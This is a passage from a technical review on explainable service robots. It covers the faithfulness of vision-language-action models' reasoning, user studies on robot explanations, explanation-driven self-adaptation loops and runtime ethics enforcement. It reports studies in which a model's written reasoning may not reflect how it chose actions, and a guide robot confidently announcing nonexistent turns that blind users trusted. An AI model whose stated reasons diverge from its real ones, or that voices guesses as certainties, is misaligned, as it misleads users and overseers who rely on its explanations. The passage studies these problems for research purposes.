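2. Leave the robot plugged in and give it a "corrected" plan. If it still doesn't move, the plan was not what stopped it.

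The test can fail when a behaviour has two causes, either of which would be enough to produce it. TIAGo's joystick controller also overrides autonomous navigation when someone enables it. If the controller is on while the robot is charging, unplugging the robot doesn't change its behaviour, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the charger didn't matter. To avoid this, the tester has to change both causes and then restore them one at a time. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of possible causes.

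Rerunning is also difficult when people are involved. A patient won't come round the corner at the same speed twice, so the tester needs repeated runs or a simulator like the one Marfil and colleagues describe for perception errors.

Still, the test has an advantage over HEXAR's scoring because it doesn't require knowing the true cause beforehand. HEXAR's researchers could mark an explanation as accurate because they had caused the fault or knew about it. A technician on a hospital ward has no list of true causes but can still unplug the robot and try again.

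### Robots controlled by one learned model

Selecting an explainer helps little if the robot has only one module. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and produces motor actions. It has no separate planner or route for an explainer to read. Luckcuck and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping learned components out of high-level decisions, but VLA developers do the opposite because one model can learn many tasks from demonstrations.

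Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act, for example that the gripper is now holding the bowl and should move to the plate. This text may not explain the action, even though it looks like an explanation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether reasoning is functional, meaning that it improves the model's performance, from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model chose the action. Reasoning can have the first property without the second, so a model could drive better after writing a paragraph that has little to do with its decision.

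One study compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models. The first had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the second had been trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. An annotator compared the two versions' reasoning on 200 samples and checked whether it fitted the scene. The extra training often brought the planned path closer to the expert driver's even when the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the path doesn't depend closely on the reasoning text, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody changed the text to see whether the path would change.

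Two studies did change the text, both with DeepThinkVLA, a VLA that controls a simulated robot arm. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave the model a corrupted instruction, which made it fail more often. The researchers then replaced its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction, but left the instruction corrupted. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, so the text clearly influences what the arm does on these tasks. The researchers had registered the test in advance, so they could not pick the best result afterwards.

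*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reported a less encouraging result. Removing the reasoning changed 18.6% of the compared actions, and replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%, so the text again had some effect. But when the researchers reversed single statements, such as changing "grasp" to "release", the actions did not reliably change to match. Reversing the chosen action led to a different gripper command in 18.8% of cases, about the same as removing the reasoning, even though the model had earlier received training meant to make its actions depend more on its reasoning.

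The two results are probably compatible. The first study used tasks where only language determines the goal, and the replacement text was the model's only correct source for it. In the second, the model could presumably tell from the image whether the gripper was holding something, so it needed the sentence less. If so, such a robot's text is better evidence of which object it is trying to fetch than of why it opened its gripper at a particular moment.

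Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly. If somebody changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning text, the car must plan a right turn, and the image must not be able to restore the original decision. Their formal model goes further and makes the planned path depend only on the last step of the reasoning. Taken literally, this is too strict for a real car, because the car also needs to know the shape of the junction, which the words "turn right" don't describe.

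They settle for consistency in training, because changing the text and rerunning the model each time would be impractical. A second model, Pinocchio, estimates whether five pairs fit together:

- the image and the description of the scene
- the description and the reason for the manoeuvre
- the reason and the chosen manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the planned path
- the reason and the planned path

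Training with these estimates as a reward improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method of aligning reasoning with actions, and by 18% over training on path error alone. These are gains in consistency, which Foutter and colleagues acknowledge is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could compute the path directly from the image and still write text consistent with it.

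Consistency can also fail when the model's stated reasoning is accurate. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a model's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. A robot that plans to put a cup on the shelf and drops it has such a gap, though the plan may have described its intention correctly and the drop may have been due to poor motor control.

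It matters more to a user that an explanation names the real cause than that its text controlled the robot. A BDI agent's explainer writes its text after the event, so the text can't have caused the action, but it can still be entirely faithful. Changing the scene instead of the text tests whether a VLA's explanation names the real cause. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If image-editing software removes the tree, the car should stay in its lane. On a set of scenes altered like this, their trained model responded 1.6 times as well as an existing one. A hospital could test a robot that says it stopped for a patient by editing the patient out of the camera image and checking whether the robot still stops.

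## When people want explanations and what the explanations do

When a service robot stops, its explanation software has to find the real cause and also decide whether anyone needs to know it, how much to tell them and when. An accurate explanation doesn't help a nurse if it comes an hour late, or a patient if it relies on an unfamiliar term such as "localisation".

### Which events need explaining

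Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. They registered the study in advance. The videos covered seven types of situation, which the study's data page, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, lists by name:

- errors, in grasping and in speech
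- inabilities, such as a broken wrist
- suboptimal behaviour, such as a poor path
- uncertainty about a location or a path
- unforeseen circumstances
- violations of social norms about conversation and distance
- ordinary successes

Participants could also say they wanted the robot to apologise or ask for help. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except ordinary success. The other responses suited far fewer situations. How strongly people wanted an explanation varied significantly between situations, but not with traits such as their general attitude towards robots.

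An explanation doesn't interrupt any work when someone is just watching a video. The study is therefore better evidence of which events need explaining than of how often a robot should speak.

Gestures don't seem to replace explanations. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports a study in which 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. The researchers varied the arm movement and whether the robot shook its head, so some viewers had more clues about the cause than others. To the researchers' surprise, viewers wanted an explanation in all six versions, but what they wanted explained varied. They wanted to know why the robot had disobeyed if it shook its head without moving its arm, and asked about its earlier behaviour if it did nothing at all.

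*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* seems to contradict this. Its 100 participants watched or read about household robots, wrote down 1,893 questions and rated the importance of each. Only about a tenth were why-questions, and these had the second-lowest average importance, 3.58 out of 5. Questions about potential problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", had the highest, 4.01.

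The difference probably arose because the videos were demonstrations in which robots completed their tasks. Ordinary success was also the only situation in which participants in the 2024 study didn't rate explanations highly. The gap is less than half a point, but it matters for the architecture because a robot can't use a log of past decisions to answer a question about something that hasn't happened. It would need something like the dry run that Luckcuck and colleagues propose.

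### Detecting that someone is puzzled

The simplest detector is a button or a spoken question, but people don't always ask. In the Pepper study, the 11 participants asked for few explanations despite instructions to find out the robot's reasons. *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023) describes them as hesitant. The spoken dialogue may have been part of the reason, since nine of the 11 mentioned feeling unsure about it. A hospital visitor without such instructions might well ask even less.

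The alternative is to predict when people will want an explanation. Wang and colleagues asked 33 people about unexpected behaviour by a kitchen robot and found that surprise strongly predicted wanting one. Each extra point on a five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

The software applies this result through a simple rule. For each action *a*, it keeps a set *N*(*a*) of actions that the user expects to follow. If the next action is not in the set, the robot explains it, and the software adds it to the set. A developer can add obvious next actions beforehand, such as driving through a door after opening it, and can keep separate sets for different users.

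This rule could leave a fault unexplained in the corridor. The first time the medicine robot stops while driving, it explains that a patient is approaching, and the software adds "stop" to the set of expected successors to "drive". If a navigation fault causes the next stop, the robot stays silent because the software now treats stopping as expected. Storing the reason along with the action would fix this, because a stop for a new reason would then count as a surprise.

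A robot could also watch for signs of confusion. Wachowiak's doctoral project, *When, What, and How to Explain?*, explores cues such as eye gaze. These cues could help with people who are reluctant to ask for an explanation, but a patient may stare at a robot out of interest rather than confusion.

### Choosing the content and the length

Wang and colleagues also had participants rate the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

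| The explanation contains | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

Explanations with too little information scored much lower than those with too much. But the participants read at their own pace, and a long list of beliefs would probably score lower if a robot read it aloud to someone carrying a tray.

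The right amount of detail also depends on the listener. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) recommends simplified explanations for everyday users and more detailed ones for developers. A layered explanation can serve both groups by starting with a short statement and giving more detail to anyone who asks. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which explanations with several levels improved comprehension, and another from the same year in which a robot's explanations sometimes failed to improve people's understanding or decisions.

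A hospital robot in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) patrols a rehabilitation unit and alerts all the staff's phones if it finds a hazard, such as a patient on the floor, or has an internal failure. Staff can then open a second layer, an optional interface for explanations. This seems right for a ward, because a nurse can go to a fallen patient without first reading how the robot detected the fall.

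### Effects on understanding and trust

Stange and Kopp tested whether explanations change people's opinion of a robot's behaviour. In an online study, 97 people watched videos of six surprising behaviours, each paired with a spoken explanation. The explanations made every behaviour significantly more understandable except the one people already understood best. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviours seem significantly more desirable, but had no significant effect on how desirable people found the rest.

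This supports explaining unwelcome behaviour first. It is also slightly worrying, because a plausible false reason might have worked just as well, and a manufacturer could use one to make people accept behaviour they ought to complain about.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* reports an experiment with a physical robot. A four-legged guide robot led 12 people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Each person walked two routes under three conditions and then rated the robot from 1 to 5:

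| Information given to the language model | Time between comments | Satisfaction with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 3 s | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | 3 s | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over a longer period and planned route | 2 s | 3.26 |

Only the difference between the last two conditions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust followed the same pattern (3.81 against 3.49), but that difference narrowly missed significance. Participants liked hearing about an obstacle and then about the robot's next move, and they reported more trust once the robot had made that move.

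Satisfaction and trust were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.95). The researchers' conclusion that better explanations are critical for increasing trust goes too far, because people gave both sets of ratings after the same walk. Someone who had enjoyed the walk may have given high marks for everything.

An explanation can affect trust later, so a questionnaire given straight after a robot's refusal may not show the benefit. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a computer firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to help them immediately. Their trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better if the robot had explained.

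These ratings don't show that people can predict the robot's next action. A direct test would show participants a new situation, such as a trolley in the corridor, and ask whether the robot will wait or go round it. If the explanations helped, people who had heard them should be right more often. Love, Andriella and Alenyà have at least taken explanations out of the laboratory. In *What Would I Do If...?*, their robot generated counterfactual explanations in real time during an "in-the-wild" experiment.

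### Reasons to explain less

A confident explanation can make people trust a robot more than they should. The guide robot sometimes announced a nonexistent turn in the two conditions where the language model received the planned route, one of which had the highest ratings. A sighted participant noticed a mismatch and so was less satisfied. But both blind or visually impaired participants said the definite wording made the robot more trustworthy, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing".

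At least some of its announcements were guesses. The prompt specified eight words or fewer, which left little room to express doubt, so wrong announcements sounded just like correct ones. The robot's object detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. The study doesn't establish whether the two participants who praised the wording heard any of the false announcements, so it illustrates the danger of overtrust but doesn't measure it.

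The obvious remedy is to have the robot state its uncertainty, which has to come from its measurements. If a language model adds "I think" to every sentence, listeners can't tell which ones to doubt. The software could instead have the robot say "there may be a turn ahead" only when the navigation system's estimate of its position error is large. People might then trust the robot less at those moments, which would be the correct response.

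Explanations also interrupt people. In the faster condition, the guide robot made a comment of up to eight words every two seconds. Eight words take roughly three seconds to say at an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute, so full-length comments would have kept the robot talking almost continuously. Sighted participants found this excessive. The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded, possibly because they relied on the comments to keep track of where they were. The faster condition also gave the language model a longer history of obstacles, so the lower ratings can't be attributed to frequency alone.

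Explaining only on request avoids most interruptions, but it leaves out people who are too hesitant to ask. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to explain errors, inabilities and breaches of social norms unprompted, and to explain routine actions only when asked. Preferences differ within any group, so users should be able to change the setting. In the guide study, one visually impaired participant wanted "near" instead of a distance in metres, while two sighted participants preferred the exact figure.

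In an emergency, a robot should brake first, give at most a short warning such as "Stop", and explain its reasons later. At one metre per second, it would cover three metres while saying an eight-word sentence. The evidence on timing is mixed but mostly compatible with this approach. *Self-Explaining Social Robots* cites an experiment by Stange and Kopp in which undesirable behaviour was better explained after the action than before it. It also cites work by Han and colleagues in which people preferred explanations on the spot. Explaining immediately after braking would be consistent with both findings.

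When a failure is foreseeable, the robot should warn people before it happens. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, study how robots should explain failures so that people can diagnose and help with problems that may stop a task. If the medicine robot's battery won't last until ward 4, a warning at the pharmacy gives somebody time to charge the robot or carry the box.

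### Finding out what people need before building

Designers can collect most of these requirements before they write any software. The household dataset came from a simple scenario survey. People who considered themselves novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while more experienced users asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions. A survey of only engineers would therefore give a misleading picture of what patients want to ask.

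*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) reports an online study of what people wanted to know about a robot's performance, followed by a study in a university lobby, where a robot repeatedly tried to put cans on a shelf. The second study tested whether people's preferences changed when they met the robot in person.

Observation can reveal needs that nobody mentions in a survey. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which concerns AI in care work and not robots, reports on interviews with six nursing staff in Germany and observation of their work. The researchers chose people with different qualifications and language backgrounds. A hospital should do the same, since a sentence that is clear to a senior nurse may confuse a trainee who is still learning the language.

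Co-design goes further by involving future users in designing the robot itself. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), participants moved from storyboards to cardboard models to full-scale prototypes of robots for an emergency department, a sleep clinic and a long-term rehabilitation facility. The three robots ended up with different jobs. For example, the emergency robot delivers medical kits and helps with registration and discharge, while the sleep-clinic robot offers storage and soft lighting. Their users will have different questions too, so one set of explanations is unlikely to suit all three.

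All these methods can miss mechanisms that people don't know exist, because people can't ask about them. Beierling and colleagues address this by comparing what experts and lay users know. They reduced the experts' explanations to a map of concepts, keeping only those that came up at least three times and that at least two experts had mentioned. They ask lay users how they think the robot learns, let them use it and then go through a video of the session with them. Concepts on the experts' map but missing from the users' account are candidates for explanation.

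Designers of the medicine robot could show nurses three identical silent stops and collect their questions, then tell them that a bed caused one stop, a patient another and a fault the third. The nurses' reactions would show which differences matter to them. An engineer could then check that the robot logs the data needed to answer each question.

### The corridor stop, told to three people

The explanation facility might describe the three stops in the corridor log as follows. The wording is invented, but each cause comes from the reference in the log's decision entry.

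| Cause | To the patient | To the nurse | To the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed in the way | "Something is blocking my way. You can walk past me." | "An object is blocking the corridor. Can you move it?" | Fixed obstacle 1.4 m ahead. Options: wait or detour. The obstacle triggered the stop. |
| Patient approaching | "Please go ahead. I'll wait." | "I think a patient is coming towards me, so I'm waiting." | Patient detected 1.4 m ahead. Options: wait or detour. The detection triggered the stop. |
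| Fault, with a patient nearby | "I can't move at the moment. Please walk round me." | "I've lost my position and can't continue. Please collect the medicine." | Position lost at 10:42:07.19. Only option: stop. The robot had also detected a patient, but this did not trigger the stop. |

The patient is about a metre away and needs to know whether to walk on, so the robot speaks to him at once. He doesn't need to hear about lost positions or late medicine. In the last case, "Please go ahead. I'll wait" would sound more reassuring but be false, and he might expect the robot to drive off once he had passed.

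The nurse gets an alert on her phone about the bed and the fault because she can do something about both. The robot's wait for the patient normally ends without her help, so she hears about it only if she asks or if the robot has stood still for an unusually long time. The words "I think" remind her that the robot could be wrong.

The technician can read the record later and has time for the detail. The last sentence matters most for the fault, because it keeps the technician from thinking the give-way rule caused the stop.

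## Using explanations to monitor and adapt the robot

Both technicians and software can act on an explanation that the medicine robot lost its position. A MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge) with an explainer can respond to the cause of a stop as well as the delay.

### The corridor stop in the loop

Suppose a robot without an explainer has only one remedy for lateness, a detour through the next corridor, and its planning step uses it after every long stop. With an explainer, the analysis step also requests the cause of the delay, the explainer traces it through the log, and the planning step chooses a response that fits the cause.

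| Cause of the stop | Without an explainer | With an explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Bed in the way | The robot takes the detour, which works | The robot takes the detour |
| Patient approaching | The robot takes the detour, perhaps across the patient's path | The robot waits, and the loop checks again later |
| Position lost | The robot sets off on a route planned from the wrong place | The robot stays put, tries to find its position and calls a technician if it can't |

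If beds cause most of the long stops, the loop without an explainer will do well in testing, and the hospital may not notice the problem until the robot loses its position.

The cause is useful in the other steps too. Once the explainer has returned "position lost", the monitoring step can start collecting the navigation software's position estimates, which it normally ignores. After the execution step, the loop can check for a specific result, such as whether the patient has got past. The shared knowledge can store the cause along with the result. Marfil and colleagues propose that robots add explanations to their knowledge once people have confirmed them, and use them to improve later behaviour. A nurse can confirm that there was a bed in the corridor, but a technician would have to check whether the navigation software failed.

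### A loop that builds explanations

In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) adapted MAPE into a loop for explaining, MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain). MAB-EX receives sensor data and past commands, and possibly users' actions and earlier explanations. The analysis step decides whether anyone needs an explanation, because someone has asked or because the system is behaving unusually.

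The build step looks up the behaviour in an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions, and returns the causes in an intermediate format. The last step translates them for the recipient, which may be an engineer, an end-user or another piece of software.

Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of a driver who has to stop before roadworks although the lane ahead looks free. The explanation is that another car is coming through the narrow section and that an emergency vehicle has registered to pass. They sketch two explanation models that could produce this explanation.

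One way to explain why a robot stopped is to use a tree with "vehicle stops" at the top and possible reasons below, each with a condition that the software can check. Engineers build the tree by hand, so it covers only the reasons they foresaw. It also identifies reasons that could have caused the stop, which may not be the ones that did. For example, if the medicine robot loses its position just as a patient comes round the corner, the tree would return both reasons because both conditions are true.

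The other model is a set of executable rules, each with a written reason. The software can search past states to answer follow-up questions, such as why a priority vehicle is registered. It could also run the rules forward to predict when the driver may pass.

MAB-EX builds an explanation instead of planning, so it does not change what the system does. Only its models change, for instance when the system behaves in a way the explanation model doesn't cover. But Blumreiter and colleagues note that engineers can integrate MAB-EX into an existing MAPE loop, whose planning step could then use the intermediate result. They did not evaluate the design.

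Building the explanation model is a lot of work. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) proposes extracting it from timed automata, which are state machines with clocks that engineers may already have written as a specification. This saves effort, but the extracted model may lack the cause a technician is looking for, because a specification describes what the robot should do and a software fault is a departure from it.

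### Choosing a change from an explanation

The adaptation itself may need explaining. Many adaptive systems use a machine-learning predictor to choose changes, and when a change fails, people struggle to find the cause. *XSA* (Camilli and Mirandola, 2022) sets out a vision of explainable self-adaptation to address this, in which explanations cover an adaptation and its effect. Its proof of concept, which uses a robotics example, produces explanations that people can understand for both successful and unsuccessful adaptations. The people who read them then decide on any further change.

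Later work puts explanations inside the planning step. *Explanation-driven Self-adaptation using Model-agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) introduced the method, and Negri, Nicolosi and colleagues extended it in *Efficient Self-Adaptation through Explanation-Driven White-Box Optimization* (2026). Their running example is a robot that searches for people after disasters. It must misclassify no more than 25% of obstacles and, while moving, keep a protective distance from people at least 90% of the time. A separate predictor for each requirement estimates whether the robot will meet it under current conditions, and planning starts if any prediction is negative.

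The explainer does its work before anyone deploys the robot. It receives the trained predictors and returns partial dependence plots, which show how each setting affects each prediction, and a ranking of the settings by influence. From the curves for individual recorded situations, the software calculates a score for giving a setting the value *x* in situation *s*:

score(*x*, *s*) = Πᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*, *s*)

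Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of meeting requirement *i* if everything else in *s* stays the same. Because the score is a product, one requirement with a probability near zero lowers the whole score.

When the robot needs to adapt, the planner finds the ten recorded situations most similar to the current one. For each, it finds the requirement with the lowest predicted value, takes the setting that most influences that requirement and moves it to the value with the best score. Then it repeats this with the remaining settings.

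This procedure alone could stop the robot completely, because a stationary robot keeps its distance from people. A second stage therefore moves the settings in small steps towards the engineers' ideal values, such as full speed. This stage ends before the probability of meeting any one requirement falls below 0.8.

Negri and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems: two versions each of a car with emergency braking, the rescue robot and a team of drones. From 200 starting conditions per system, the method's success rates were very close to those of two search methods that use no explanations. The method did better than its 2024 version on the harder systems, by 9.8% on average for the drones. One of the two search methods ran out of memory on the harder rescue robot. The explanations were meant to reduce the computation needed for planning, and the paper reports that the planner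 reached good solutions more efficiently.

The harder rescue robot is an odd test, though, because it can adjust eight of its nine factors, while the paper lists only four as adjustable. The other five are the battery level, the smoke and three facts about the obstacle, so at least three of the four extra "settings" must be things that no robot can set. The test is acceptable for measuring how planning performs with more settings, but it is weak evidence about rescue robots.

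As in the hospital mission, the plots explain predictions rather than events, so they help a planner choose between settings only after it has established that a setting is the problem. If a robot is waiting behind a bed, for example, raising its speed limit won't help.

*Counterfactual Self-adaptation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Camilli, 2026) describes a related approach that uses counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the prediction to change. These explanations suit planning because each one already contains a possible change.

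### Correcting the predictor

Benecchi and colleagues use the adaptations that failed in the hospital escort mission to improve the predictor. After the robot adapts, the software checks the new settings with the slower model checker. If the model checker and the predictor give different results on whether the mission meets the requirement, LIME takes the predictor and the failed settings as input and returns the factors that most influenced the prediction.

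The software then generates 50 new settings close to the failed one, varying the influential factors most. The model checker estimates the probability of success for each, and the software retrains the predictor on the results.

After this repair, the success rate rose by 11.33 percentage points, compared with 10.0 points when the software picked the 50 settings at random from the same neighbourhood. Most of the gain therefore came from having more data near the mistake, and only about 1.3 points from the explanation. Benecchi and colleagues measured the gain by repeating the same 100 requests, including the ones that had failed, so the predictor may improve less on new situations.

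The repair may also come too late for the patient who needed it and help only later ones, unless the hospital checks settings in parallel. Checking 50 settings one after another, at about 16 seconds each, takes nearly 14 minutes. The mission's longest time limit is 700, presumably in seconds, which is under 12 minutes.

### Recovering from a failed plan

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, took the explanation all the way to a corrected plan. Their software first summarises the robot's experience at three levels:

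- For every camera frame, it lists the relevant objects, their states and their positions relative to each other. It also identifies sounds, such as running water.
- From these frames, it keeps the ones in which something changed, a sound began or ended, or the robot finished a subgoal. It describes each in a few lines of text.
- At the top level, it keeps only the situation at the end of each subgoal.

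GPT-4 then checks the subgoals in order. If the robot missed one, the model receives the events up to that moment and explains what went wrong. If the robot achieved every subgoal but still failed the task, the model looks for a mistake in the plan. A second prompt gives the model the explanation, the original plan, the final state and the goal, and the model writes a new plan. The software replaces each step with the closest action the robot can perform.

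In one example, a robot can't put a pot on the stove after 44 seconds because it dropped the pot at 36 seconds. The summary includes the sound of something falling, so the model can identify the drop. In another, a mug won't go into a coffee machine because a cup is already inside. With the explanation, the model makes a new plan that removes the cup first, whereas without it the model repeats the original plan.

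Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones:

| | Mistake in carrying out the plan | Mistake in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, informative explanation (simulated) | 88.4% | 84.2% |
| Task completed after correction (simulated) | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| Task completed after correction without an explanation (simulated) | 41.9% | 56.1% |
| Correct, informative explanation (real) | 68.8% | 78.6% |

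The percentages are consistent with 43 failures of the first kind and 57 of the second, so the explanation raised the number of completed tasks from 50 to 80 out of 100. The effect is much larger than in the predictor repair, probably because the explanation identifies the obstacle the new plan must deal with.

The simulated robot's task was easier than a real robot's because the software received the true identity and state of every object. In the real-world tests, a person steered a robot arm through failures in a toy kitchen, and Liu and colleagues scored only the explanations, so the tests don't show whether the corrections would have worked on the real arm. The method also assumes that nothing else in the surroundings changes during the task, which is rarely true in a hospital corridor.

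The explanations that people mark as correct are not always the most useful for repair. One reduced version of the system, which used only the top-level summary, explained 76.7% of the mistakes in carrying out a plan and recovered from 51.2%. Another version, which skipped the step-by-step check of subgoals, explained 46.5% but recovered from 60.5%. Anyone using explanations for recovery should therefore measure recovery directly.

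*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), which presents a later system for narrating a robot's experience, still treated REFLECT as the state of the art in failure explanation. It ran REFLECT without sound because its robot had no microphone. This may have put REFLECT at a disadvantage, since removing sound in the original test cut correct explanations of real mistakes in carrying out a plan from 68.8% to 50%, though that is a difference of only three cases out of 16. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4 and would probably reason better from the same summary, but they still could not identify a dropped object that no sensor had detected.

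### The loop, the operator and the engineer

The loop needs a cause from a fixed list within seconds, preferably with an estimate of how likely it is, and fluent wording doesn't help. An occasional false statement also does more damage here than in a conversation. In the HEXAR test, for example, the merged answer about the charging robot included a false criticism of the plan, which a user might ignore but a loop would act on by changing the plan.

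An operator who has to approve a change needs to see its cause, the change itself and its disadvantages. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2022) address the disadvantages in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*. One such trade-off might be a faster escort that meets the deadline but tires the patient. Approval matters most when the change affects people. Benecchi and colleagues include the walking speeds of the patient and the doctor among the factors that their planner can change. Unlike a robot's speed, a patient's speed can't be set by software, which can only ask the patient to hurry, and a nurse should be able to block that request. A nurse who also has to approve every detour round a bed will soon approve all changes without reading them.

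Engineers need explanations that cover many events together. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023) points out that developers who define when a system should adapt would have to anticipate every state of its environment, which isn't feasible. Explanations of past adaptations can show them what they missed. Some systems use a numerical reward to learn when to adapt, and explanations can also reveal mistakes in how developers defined that reward.

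An engineer may also have to act when the loop is working well. Suppose the medicine robot loses its position forty times in a month and recovers correctly every time, but thirty of these losses happen beside the same glass door. Nobody complains because the deliveries arrive nearly on time, and only someone who looks at all the causes together will think of putting a marker on the door.

### Adapting to the wrong cause

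An explanation can make adaptation worse. Suppose the perception software mistakes a coat stand for a patient. The explainer correctly returns the belief that stopped the robot, so the loop waits for the supposed patient to pass. A loop without an explainer would have taken the detour and delivered the medicine. If the loop also stores "patient approaching" as the cause, it may wrongly learn that patients stand in this corridor for hours.

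Testing a change in simulation catches some mistakes, as the model checker does for the hospital mission. But a simulator that starts from the robot's own world model repeats any errors in that model. If the robot has lost its position, the simulated detour starts from the wrong estimated position and succeeds, even if the real one would fail. A better test simulates the change under every cause that is still possible and rejects it if any result is dangerous. The robot has time to run this test while standing still, but not when it is about to hit someone.

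Another safeguard is to act only above a set confidence level. Negri and colleagues apply their threshold of 0.8 to each requirement separately, so reaching it does not guarantee an 80% chance of meeting all the requirements together. The drone team has 12 requirements. If each had a probability of exactly 0.8 and they were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. The paper notes that the requirements may well not be independent, so the true figure could be much higher.

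The threshold also measures confidence in the result of a change and not in the cause of the problem. For the cause, a simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *p* be the probability that a bed is blocking the corridor, *G* the time that a detour saves if this is true, and *L* the time that it loses if it is false. The detour is worth taking if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

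If the detour would save 3 minutes when the bed is there and lose 12 when it isn't, the loop should choose the detour only if the probability that the bed is there is above 80%. This calculation works for delays, but if a change could injure a patient, the hospital should forbid it outright instead of counting the injury as a number of minutes.

The loop can also undo a change that doesn't help. Benecchi and colleagues' framework detects a bad adaptation afterwards and improves the predictor for next time, but it has no step for undoing the change. Software can restore an old speed limit if it has saved the value, but it can't undo having driven across a patient's path. It is also hard to judge from one mission whether a change has helped. A setting with a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten, so a loop that reverts after every failure will discard good settings.

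A quicker check is to compare what happens next with what the explanation implies. If a patient caused the stop, the object in front of the robot should move away within about thirty seconds. If it doesn't, the loop should stop relying on the explanation and call a nurse. She would see that the object is a coat stand, and the medicine would be a minute or two late.

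## Enforcing rules while the robot runs

An adaptation loop changes a robot's behaviour to get the job done, whereas an enforcer changes it to keep to a rule, even if the job then takes longer or stops. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer called SLEEC@run.time. Its example is a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and a strict diet in a rehabilitation centre. The rules cover actions a task planner would normally leave out, such as closing the door before a patient who wants privacy starts training.

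### The form of a rule

A SLEEC rule has a default and any number of exceptions in a fixed order. With two exceptions it looks like this:

IF *C*₀ THEN *O*₀
UNLESS *C*₁ IN WHICH CASE *O*₁
UNLESS *C*₂ IN WHICH CASE *O*₂

Each *C* is a condition that the robot can check, and each *O* is an obligation made up of one or more actions. In SLEEC@run.time, the robot has to do

- *O*₀ if *C*₀ is true and *C*₁ is false
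- *O*₁ if *C*₀ and *C*₁ are true and *C*₂ is false
- *O*₂ if all three are true.

If *C*₀ is false, the rule requires nothing. A rule can also have a scope, such as mealtimes, and an obligation can have a delay or a deadline. For example, the robot has five minutes to wake a sleeping patient gently for a meal and must alert a nurse if that fails.

Rule writers start from broad principles such as autonomy, which a robot can't measure, so they look for something it can detect instead. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a proxy. For the paper's home-care robot, one proxy for autonomy is whether a person who has fallen agrees to a call for help. The rule writers add exceptions when somebody thinks of a situation in which the default rule would do harm.

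The home-care robot's rules can conflict. It has to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It also has to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if that person refuses, it must not call during the next four minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off one minute after the refusal, the robot can't obey both the smoke-alarm rule and the ban on calling. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves time for the call.

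### Food between meals and unfinished exercises

The rehabilitation robot has nine rules. The one about food between meals, S4, has a single exception:

If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot must explain why the patient can't eat now, unless the patient's glucose is low, in which case it must give the patient an approved snack and inform the nurse.

If a patient asks for a biscuit at three o'clock and her glucose is normal, the robot explains why she has to wait. If her glucose is low, she gets a snack and the nurse gets a message. If her glucose is low but she doesn't ask for food, S4 requires no action, and the robot's ordinary health monitoring has to handle the low glucose.

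The exercise rule, S2, applies during training and has three exceptions:

IF the patient is not exercising, THEN show the next exercise after one minute,
UNLESS the patient did too few repetitions, IN WHICH CASE encourage the patient,
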